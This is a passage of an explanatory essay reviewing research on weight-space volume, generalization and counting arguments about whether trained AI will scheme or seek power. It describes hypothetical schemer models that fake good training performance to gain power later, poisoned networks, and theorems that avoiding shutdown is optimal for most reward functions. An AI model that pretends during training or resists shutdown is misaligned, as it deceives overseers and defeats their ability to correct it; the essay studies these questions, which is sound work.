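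They also measure these regions by the initialization distribution instead of ordinary volume, because some of the regions are infinite. For example, several pixels are always blank in one set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the network's answers.

### One in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of about 1 in 10<sup>3.6 × 10<sup>8</sup></sup>. The denominator is a one followed by 360 million zeros, and they compare the odds to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

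Like Pythia 31M, any network of that size that has learned something in detail will have a tiny local volume. The volume is a product of 31 million factors, and an average factor of about 10<sup>−12</sup> per weight is enough to make it almost zero. So someone who calls a dangerous setting of the weights "astronomically improbable" under initialization is right, but every useful setting is astronomically improbable too, as was the jumbled sequence of 92 coin tosses.

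The figure also depends heavily on the cutoff. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia, the local volume grew roughly as the cutoff raised to the power n/2. At that rate, raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would make the same network about 10<sup>15,000,000</sup> times more probable.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on a standard set of small photographs. They "poisoned" one copy by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of pictures, so that it fitted its training data but did badly on new data. The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, whether or not they used importance sampling. The difference also appeared when they measured local volume using only training pictures that both networks handled well. They hope that such estimates will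 eventually help to detect hidden misbehaviour.

The comparison has to be between networks at a similar stage of training, because local volume tends to shrink as a network learns. A finished model usually has a smaller local volume than it had halfway through training, when it performed worse. For much of the training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume because the poison was holding back its learning. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps.

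Even at the end of training, a smaller local volume doesn't make bad networks rarer as a class, because there may be more of them. If each good region is 10<sup>100</sup> times the size of each bad one, but there are 10<sup>200</sup> times as many bad regions, the bad regions together take up 10<sup>100</sup> times as much volume as the good ones.

Training can also favour some regions over others. Let I be a region's probability under initialization, T its probability after training, and E = T/I the factor by which training has raised it. For two regions A and B,

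T(A)/T(B) = I(A)/I(B) × E(A)/E(B)

In the example with one weight, the failing range starts out 1.28 times as probable as the working range. Training multiplies the failing range's probability by 2.7 and the working range's by 147, so afterwards the failing range is 0.023 times as probable as the working range. Local volume is evidence about I. We can use it to predict what training will produce only if E is about the same for both regions, or if the difference in I is big enough to outweigh the difference in E.

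### The volume hypothesis

Neural networks usually have enough weights to memorize random labels, yet training tends to find settings that also work on new data. According to the volume hypothesis, this is because, among settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't. If so, a training algorithm doesn't need to favor networks that generalize, and it rarely produces failing ones because they occupy so little of the volume.

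The strongest form of the hypothesis is that E is equal for any two regions with the same training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that differences in I usually outweigh differences in E.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis by drawing random weights until they found a setting that classified every training example correctly, a method called guess and check. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a few examples at a time.

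Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match came from the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. Peleg and Hein used 16 pictures of handwritten zeros and sevens, and collected 2,000 networks from each method. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, its networks classified 83.6% of new pictures correctly on average, against 82.8% for guess and check. When it started from the smaller weights standard in practice, its average rose to 96.3%.

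The large starting weights make the network's outputs large, so its loss is close to zero as soon as it gets every example right. SGD then has almost no loss left to reduce, and it stops with some examples only just on the correct side of the decision boundary. Guess and check isn't affected, because in these networks multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest.

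Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check, which already fitted all 16 pictures, and it improved almost all of them. They conclude that the best networks occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for datasets of this size, but guess and check is impractical for much larger ones. Someone labelling pictures by tossing a coin would get all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each extra picture doubles the number of attempts needed.

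Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using methods from physics. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as energy, and estimated the volume of settings at each combination of training loss and performance on new data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had done this for one small network, and Yang and colleagues extended it to house prices, handwritten digits, the properties of polymers and other tasks. At low training loss, the settings with the most volume generally did about as well as SGD's networks on new data, or better. In one check on a network with 362 weights and 250 pictures of digits, the high-volume settings got about 76% of new pictures right, against 68% for SGD.

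The advantage shrank as the networks got wider. On a task with points arranged in spirals, it was gone at 1,000 units per layer, although that comparison was with Adam because SGD did much worse. The journal version, published in April 2026, also reports a stronger advantage in narrower networks.

### Counting networks

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that the two sides disagree because they used different amounts of data. To test this, Pakman and colleagues needed to sample random networks that fit hundreds of examples, which guess and check can't do.

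Each weight can take only two values, 1 and −1, so volume becomes a count of settings and nobody has to choose limits for the weights. The basic network has 75,958 weights and so about 10<sup>22,866</sup> possible settings. The goal is to find the density of states g(A, Q), the number of settings that get A training examples and Q test examples right.

They estimate g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings that corrects itself as it goes:

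1. Start with the same guess for every g(A, Q), and with a factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and work out the new A and Q.
3. Accept the change if the current guess for the new combination is no larger than for the old one. Otherwise accept it with probability g(old)/g(new).
4. Multiply the guess for wherever the walk now is by f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
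5. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and carry on, until f is almost exactly 1.

If one combination contains a million times as many settings as another, a walk without corrections would visit it about a million times as often. The visits even out only when the guess for the larger combination is a million times the guess for the smaller one, so the guesses then show the relative sizes. Pakman and colleagues save time by considering only settings that get at most five training examples wrong, and by running several walks over overlapping ranges of test accuracy. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

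They then look at the settings that get every training example right and find the test accuracy most of them have. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent, which here uses the whole training set at every step. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of pictures of clothing, each in ten classes. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the error rate of random networks divided by that of trained ones.

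| Dataset | Training pictures | Random networks, % correct | Trained networks, % correct | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

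Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the dataset grows. The gap does shrink in both halves of the table, though for a deeper network on MNIST it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. But some shrinkage is inevitable as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, random networks went from making 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones to making 2.2 times as many. Someone who cares about how often a network fails could reasonably say that the advantage of training had grown. (With SGD in place of full gradient descent, the ratio for this network falls, from 1.6 to 1.4.)

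The amount of data can't fully explain the disagreement either. Yang and colleagues found that high-volume settings outperformed SGD with 250 pictures of digits, and also with only 40 points in a spiral. Pakman and colleagues found that random networks were well behind with 300 pictures. The networks differ in other ways that may matter more. Yang and colleagues' digit classifier had 362 continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues' binary networks had more than 75,000 weights.

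The two studies also condition on different events. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, count every network that gets all its training examples right, including those that barely do. Yang and colleagues compare networks with the same low training *loss*, which excludes many of the borderline ones, so the remaining networks could plausibly generalize better. "Most networks that fit the data generalize well" may therefore be true under one definition of fitting and false under the other, even with the same distribution over weights.

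### Good networks in small regions

Evidence from larger datasets complicates the link between volume and failure. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data. For each network, they estimated the volume of the region around it in which the loss stayed below a threshold, usually 0.1, on the same small dataset.

On MNIST, a network trained on only 60 pictures classifies about 67.5% of new pictures correctly, and a network trained on all 60,000 classifies 97.7% correctly. Both fit the 60 pictures, but the region of weight settings around the worse network is much larger. Fan and colleagues think this is why training on 60 pictures never finds the better one. When they used more pictures to measure the regions, the one around the worse network shrank fastest, and it vanished once the added pictures pushed that network's loss over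 the threshold.

This supports the idea that training favours large regions, but contradicts the idea that large regions contain the best networks. Networks trained on extra pictures with wrong labels also had smaller regions, and adding about 3% of such pictures was enough to make the regions noticeably smaller. So a network with a small region may have learned something false, or it may have learned more of the truth. An auditor who flagged every network with an unusually small region could therefore flag the best ones.

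Volume can also shrink while a network gets better. Fan and colleagues trained a network on arithmetic with remainders for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500. Its training loss hardly changed, but its volume fell steadily and its accuracy on new problems rose greatly.

In that task, and in another involving spirals, training on larger datasets sometimes produced networks whose regions were smaller than those of other networks that also fitted the data. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions could still add up to a large total. That is a fair defence of the volume hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one region at a time.

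### Cubing a weight

All these volumes also depend on how the programmer wrote the network. If a weight w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, it lies within 0.001 of zero with probability 0.001. Now suppose the program instead stores a number v and uses v³ wherever it used w. The two programs can compute exactly the same functions. But if v is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the probability that w = v³ lies within 0.001 of zero is 0.1, because v only has to lie within 0.1 of zero. By the change-of-variables formula, a uniform v gives w a density that is very high near zero.

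The choice of distribution can also change which of two networks is more probable. Suppose one network requires w within 0.001 of zero, and another requires w within 0.01 of 0.5. If w is uniform, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, so the second network is ten times as probable. If v is uniform, the probabilities are 0.1 and about 0.0053, so the first is about 19 times as probable.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues made a related objection in their 2017 paper *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Many researchers believed that networks generalize well if their loss stays low when the weights change slightly. But in many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a = b = 1. Adding 0.01 to b changes the output by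 1%. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the network computes the same thing, but adding 0.01 to b doubles the output. Rescaling can therefore make such a network as sensitive as we like to small changes in its weights without affecting how well it works.

The same example shows how a volume can be infinite. The settings with ab between 0.99 and 1.01 form a strip whose width at each positive a is 0.02/a. The strip narrows so slowly as a grows that its total area is infinite. If a and b instead come from bell curves with standard deviation 1, the strip and its mirror image, where both are negative, have a combined probability of about 0.27%.

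Fan and colleagues note that this kind of rescaling can leave the volume they measure unchanged. This happens when each layer has one weight, because the region becomes longer in one direction and narrower in the other by the same factor. But layers usually have different numbers of weights. If the first has 300 weights and the second has 100, doubling the value of each weight in the first and halving each in the second multiplies the volume by 2<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. Fan and colleagues reduce such effects by adjusting the lengths of their random steps to the size of the weights in each layer.

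The best reply to these objections is that the coordinates aren't arbitrary, because the training program uses particular ones. It draws the starting weights from a distribution in those coordinates, and anyone who prefers v can convert that distribution without changing any probabilities. Gradient descent also depends on the program's coordinates, because it changes each stored number in proportion to how steeply the loss varies with that number. If the program stores v, a small step changes w by 9v⁴ times as much as it would if the program stored w. When w is 0.001, v is 0.1 and the factor is 0.0009, so the weight moves about 1,100 times more slowly. Training the two programs will therefore produce different networks, even though both can represent the same ones.

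Knowing how the factory makes its cubes would settle that puzzle in the same way. The reply therefore solves the coordinate problem for the initialization distribution and the distribution of trained networks, but not for someone who speaks of the "volume" of failing networks without saying how the program stores or draws its weights.

The optimizer also matters. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly cancels the unevenness in how weights map to functions, and so loses some of the tendency towards simple functions that they attribute to volume. If they are right, SGD and Adam could produce failing networks at different rates from the same starting distribution.

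### Training the same model again

A developer can estimate how often training produces a failing network by running it many times and counting the failures. Each run uses a different random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks are a direct sample from the distribution of trained networks, so the developer doesn't need to measure a volume of weight settings or choose coordinates for them.

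In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) started with one copy of BERT, an early language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it doesn't. A developer who trained one model and gave it only the ordinary test couldn't have known how well it would do on these other questions.

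Peleg and Hein also took a large sample of this sort, with 2,000 networks for each way of choosing the starting weights. The jump in average accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3% shows that the result depends on the training procedure, including the scale of the starting weights, so a failure rate measured for one procedure may not hold for another.

If none of 2,000 training runs produces a failing network, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure at 0.15%. For 100 runs the limit is about 3%, and for a single run it is 95%. Developers can train small classifiers thousands of times, but training the largest language models costs so much that a developer may complete only one full run. The developer can test that one model as thoroughly as any other, but its good behaviour is very weak evidence of what another seed would have produced.

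Scherlis and Belrose suggest a way to reduce the number of runs needed. Researchers could measure the region of *starting* weights that lead to the same behaviour after training, instead of the region around a trained network. In the example with one weight, they would measure the range above 0.6, where training begins, rather than the range from 0.7 to 0.9, where it ends. The probability of the starting region under the initialization distribution is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that this works for failures, and it would require finding at least one set of starting weights that leads to a failing network, which is very hard when failures are rare.

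## How many of the goals an AI could learn are harmful?

Developers can seldom train a large model more than a few times, so nobody has measured how often training produces one with harmful goals. Some researchers have tried to answer the question by counting the goals a model could have. In a counting argument, an outcome is judged likely because it occurs in most of the possible cases. The conclusion of the best-known counting argument about AI is that a model that performs well in training is probably pretending.

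### Many ways to pretend

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training rewards the model. A model might collect the coins because it wants coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward. A schemer might instead want as many paperclips or staples as possible for the rest of time. It would collect the coins so that training won't change its goals before it can act on them.

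The argument has four steps:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. So among the models that get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

If the proviso in step 2 fails, far fewer goals would give a model a reason to scheme. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals however well the schemer performs, or it might never get enough power to make the wait worthwhile.

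As with the positive integers, if there are infinitely many possible goals, "more" in step 3 has no settled meaning until someone supplies a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of goals. Carlsmith accepts this in a footnote, but adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many weight settings, so those can be counted.

He calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. Step 4 follows if training picks among the individual models as though each were equally likely, and he isn't sure that's a good approximation. As a made-up example, he supposes there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can halve the remaining goals, a hundred steps would overcome that imbalance, and as he understands it, training a very large model may take more than a million. But the steps have to select against schemers, which by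 assumption also get high reward. One reason he sees for hope is that schemers must put effort into plotting, which may lower their performance.

He is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument and admits is "unprincipled and informal". On this argument, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers. The argument still depends partly on the number of goals. A model could also perform well because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, but he wouldn't give this possibility much weight, because only one peculiar goal leads to it.

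His own estimate is about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, aware of its situation, and trained by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humans would not be an AI's favourite among all the things it could create. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges reads this as a counting argument and collects similar earlier statements. In one, Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits could specify, which gives a claim that at least one mind has some property 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> chances to be true. That is a good reason to think that a mind with almost any goal is possible, but it doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to build one.

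Gyges compares the argument with the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise because nearly all sequences of amino acids are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing new ones at random. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Developers likewise start from existing models and train on text that people wrote. This refutes any argument that treats building an AI as a random draw from all possible minds. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's version, which counts only the goals that training doesn't rule out.

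### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would have predicted the failure of modern AI. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, it has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do anything on them. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, and by the logic of step 4 we should expect training to produce one.

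They work this out for a network trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any sum to any pair, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions. The network trained on 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all of those right still has about 430 million digits. The share of them that would also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but we can estimate it by hand. If N is the number of remaining problems, there are about 2<sup>N</sup> ways to choose which half to get right, and a random function gets that half right with probability 19,999<sup>−N/2</sup>. So the share is about

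2<sup>N</sup> × 19,999<sup>−N/2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−185,000,000</sup>

Yet the trained network generalized to new problems. Wider networks can represent more functions than narrow ones, most of them bad, but they usually generalize better.

Networks can also represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why training fails to find them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%, even though bad settings lay close to its path.

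The parallel with overfitting shows that an outcome produced by more functions isn't necessarily more likely. It is much weaker evidence that schemers are rare. Researchers refuted the prediction of overfitting by testing networks on new questions, but a schemer would answer those questions correctly too. Success on them shows that training favours networks that carry a pattern over to similar inputs, and both schemers and honest models do that.

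Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate requires evidence about what training favours, which they offer briefly. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. If that tendency holds in large models, it is direct evidence against scheming and doesn't depend on counting possible goals.

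Belrose and Pope also object to indifference over goals because, as with the cube factory, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Carlsmith's four kinds of model are those that want the coins, those that want something close to the coins, those that want the reward, and schemers. If we treat the four kinds as equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 25%. If we instead treat every individual goal as equally likely, and there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for each of the others, the probability is almost 100%.

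Huemer's restriction might justify the second calculation, because it allows indifference over whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If a model had a separate "goal slot" and machinery that would pursue any goal put there, the goal would explain the model's behaviour, and we could be indifferent about the contents of the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, since a network that can pursue any goal has to retain a lot of information that is useless for the goal it has. They regard a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies is also snapping at small black dots in the air, and on their view there is no further fact about which of the two it is pursuing. The number of possible goals would then depend on how finely we describe them.

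Carlsmith answers that some goals explain behaviour in a stronger sense. For example, someone who buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there has that aim in mind when he buys it. This seems right for people and may be right for capable AIs. But the calculation still fails, because goals also have causes. Training sets the weights, and the weights determine the goal, so under Huemer's rule we would spread probability over the weights or something more basic still.

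### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments himself, replied that he had meant to count the ways of implementing functions, such as weight settings or computer programs, rather than the functions themselves. Simple functions then count for more. He illustrated the mistake with points that lie on a line. A great many different programs draw that line, so it is wrong to count it as only one way to fit the points, against a vast number of ways to memorize them and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

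Suppose a program is a string of 1,000 bits, and the computer ignores everything after an instruction to stop. If the rule for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2<sup>900</sup> programs draw the line. If memorizing the points takes 600 bits, 400 are left, so about 2<sup>400</sup> programs memorize the points, whatever they do elsewhere. Although more functions memorize the points, 2<sup>500</sup> times as many programs draw the line. If we count programs instead of functions, the argument implies that networks generalize, so the parallel with overfitting no longer refutes it.

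Steven Byrnes applies the same idea to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. The list of goals that begins with aardvarks and abacuses is much longer than the list containing only helpfulness. Equivalently, a program that takes its goal from whatever bits happen to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

Whether schemers come out ahead depends on what else they need. Suppose a helpful model needs 50 particular bits to specify its goal. A schemer can have any bits in those places, but needs e extra bits for the machinery that makes it pretend. If the two are otherwise alike, then

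number of schemers / number of helpful models = 2<sup>50 − e</sup>

Schemers are about a billion times as numerous as helpful models if e = 20, but helpful models are about a thousand times as numerous as schemers if e = 60. Byrnes thinks the extra requirement hardly matters when the question is about a very powerful AI, because we have already assumed that it can plan and deceive. Carlsmith, who measures the requirement in time spent thinking instead of bits, guesses that it outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but he isn't sure that either makes much difference. Neither has a figure for a real network.

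Another commenter on the essay asks what counting adds once the alternatives have different weights. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender answers that such an argument always needs a measure, and that under every reasonable measure he can think of, most of the likely generalizations are ones he wouldn't want. He would have to defend the second claim for each measure.

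Alex Turner made this point in a 2024 memo inspired by an early draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He thinks that repairing the argument would require estimating how much of the space of weight settings leads to scheming, which is far harder than counting functions. He reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands that space well enough to do this. Turner considers counting programs even less relevant than counting functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks. Even a good estimate of volume wouldn't show how likely scheming is, because training can favour small regions over large ones, as the single-weight example showed.

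Turner concludes that the counting arguments give roughly no evidence that a model trained on text and lightly adjusted with human feedback will become a schemer. He leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so his conclusion covers less of current practice than it did when he wrote.

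### How much does ignorance leave?

Carlsmith conceded that his hazy argument would have given substantial weight to overfitting too, but he didn't think this discredited it. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give a high probability to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that the week before, Bob played golf, though the town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have led us to expect the cinema, but we have learned little about what he likes to eat. Carlsmith thinks we likewise learn little about which goals an AI will acquire from training's tendency to avoid overfitting.

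Belrose and Pope see little difference between the hazy and strict arguments. They say that both depend on roughly equal probabilities, and that the hazy one doesn't even specify what the "ways" of becoming a schemer are.

Giving the hazy argument some numbers shows what is left of it. Suppose someone is undecided between two views of training. On the first, the more goals of a kind there are, the more likely training is to produce one of them, so a schemer is practically certain. On the second, training is equally likely to produce any of the four kinds of model, so the probability of a schemer is 25%. If she thinks the two views are equally likely, her overall probability of a schemer is 62.5%. If the evidence about overfitting then convinces her that the first view is wrong, it falls to 25%. That isn't negligible, but it comes entirely from dividing the models into four kinds.

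Carlsmith is right that ignorance about training can't justify a probability of 0.1%, but it can't justify 25% either, at least not to someone who divides up the possibilities differently. A set of distributions would represent this ignorance better than either figure.

### From chords to minds

In May 2026, a writer on the online forum LessWrong compared the question of an AI's goals to Bertrand's chord, which has no definite probability of being long until we know how it is drawn. The writer argued that people who count goals project a complicated system onto a simple space, and that the proportions they see depend on the projection, just as Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on some maps.

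One commenter accepted that we could spread our uncertainty over many different spaces, but said that minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The writer answered that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments". The commenter had counted the distributions under which such minds are rare and inferred that the right distribution is probably one of them. That inference requires a distribution over distributions. Shackel made the same point about averaging the methods for drawing a chord.

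The commenter then gave a definite sample space, which was every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network with fixed-precision weights. He said some of the resulting networks would be superintelligent, but he expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. He said we'd have to add a lot of very specific information to the distribution to make friendly ones common.

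The writer thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but replied with an example from biology. He supposed that most of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce a blob of brain or something similar, and that hardly any would produce an organism with legs. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that exist, because natural selection favoured them.

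Nobody has counted those sequences, but even if the details are wrong, the example shows that an outcome can be extremely rare among the possibilities yet common among the results of a selective process. Training is such a process, and it uses a very large amount of specific information, much of it about people. But it may not favour friendliness as evolution favoured legs. Legs helped animals survive, whereas a scheming model would get the same reward as a friendly one for as long as it kept up the pretence. The writer claimed only that we don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces friendly AIs.

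The writer and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed. The writer agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence. The commenter, using numbers he said he had made up on the spot, gave a random superintelligent network one chance in 10<sup>9,999</sup> of being friendly, then raised this to about 20% after training on text and maybe 50% after further training. His final estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his beliefs about training rather than on the count. He also objected to refusing to give a probability. He said that anyone who would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does has an implied probability. That is true, but accepting this bet shows only that their probability of survival is above about one in 100 billion.

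### Theorems about most reward functions

The counting arguments so far have lacked an agreed list of alternatives. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove theorems in a setting where the list is exact. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The theorems concern which choices are optimal for most reward functions.

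In a simple case, an agent can go left to end state A, or go right and choose between end states B and C. It stays in its end state forever, so only the rewards for A, B and C matter in the long run. If these rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

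This holds for any continuous distribution, including bell curves and fat-tailed ones. If going right gave access to n end states instead of two, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99.9% when n is 999. If A represents being switched off, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions, in this sense of "most".

The result depends heavily on the rewards being independent. Suppose the rewards follow bell curves and those for B and C have a correlation of 0.9, because the two states are similar in most ways that matter. Going right is then optimal only about 55% of the time. If B and C always have the same reward, the figure is 50%, because having both options is no better than having one.

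Turner and colleagues define "most" without assuming independence. They take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. The function's orbit is the set of all these rearrangements. If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the orbit has six members.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
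| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Swapping the rewards for A and B turns any function that favours left into one that favours right, so at least half of every orbit must favour right. The proof for larger environments also uses swaps. If the options on one side contain a copy of those on the other, a swap pairs each reward function that favours the smaller side with one that favours the larger. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

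The follow-up paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" in one small environment. It adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions based on Pac-Man's states would make dying immediately optimal.

The theorems also apply to distributions over reward functions, where it is easier to see what "most" leaves out. Suppose the reward for A is uniform between 0 and 1, while those for B and C are uniform between 0 and 0.5. Going right is then optimal with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The orbit contains two other distributions, in which B or C has the wide range, and in each of them going right is optimal with probability 5/6. Going right is therefore more likely than not to be optimal under two of the three distributions. But if the designers have chosen the first distribution, the other two don't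 affect what their agent will do.

Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters, and acknowledge in a footnote that giving each one vote is a choice of measure, since people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. The theorems are about numbers of reward functions, so they hold without any distribution over the orbit, but anyone who uses them to predict what an AI will do has to supply one.

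Reward functions also differ from the goals a trained system learns. The theorems describe optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner argues in his memo that reward in modern training mostly controls how strongly each update changes the network, so a trained network need not have reward as its goal. He regrets the thousands of hours he spent on these proofs, which he considers irrelevant counting arguments.

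Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, either money or a large army could give an agent more power, depending on what it wants to do. He finds the claim more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

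### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the counting argument's assumption that goals are drawn at random and asks how much follows from it. He imagines a perfectly rational agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random. He finds that she would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and would tend to preserve her desires.

The first tendency arises even though a random desire could be for anything. Suppose Sia can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and how much she likes each of the four is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, which is extreme less often than a single draw, so the coin toss is her best option only about 30% of the time rather than a third.

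This complicates the argument that an AI would seek power. Gallow says that Sia is somewhat biased towards actions that give her more choices later, because more of her possible plans begin with them. But she is also somewhat biased against these actions, because they make the future less predictable. He has no idea which bias will be stronger in any particular decision.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that nobody can show that AIs will seek power in a problematic way without more substantive assumptions about what those AIs are like and what they want. It argues that some of these may have to be technical assumptions about how the AIs work.

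Gallow draws Sia's desires on the assumption that how much she likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other. Critics have questioned this, because we'd expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Another critic says that he sometimes compares individual plans when he should compare groups of them. Suppose Sia has 100 plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 99 of them begin with improving her technology. Each of those 99 has only a 50% chance of beating the remaining plan, but there is a 99% chance that the best plan begins with improving her technology.

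Gallow invites people who reject his probability distribution over Sia's desires to say which one they would use instead. It is fair to ask this of anyone who claims that a randomly chosen goal would probably lead to seeking power. A critic who thinks that similar worlds should have similar values has given part of an answer, but many distributions have that property, and they may imply different probabilities of seeking power.

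### Which goals does training favour?

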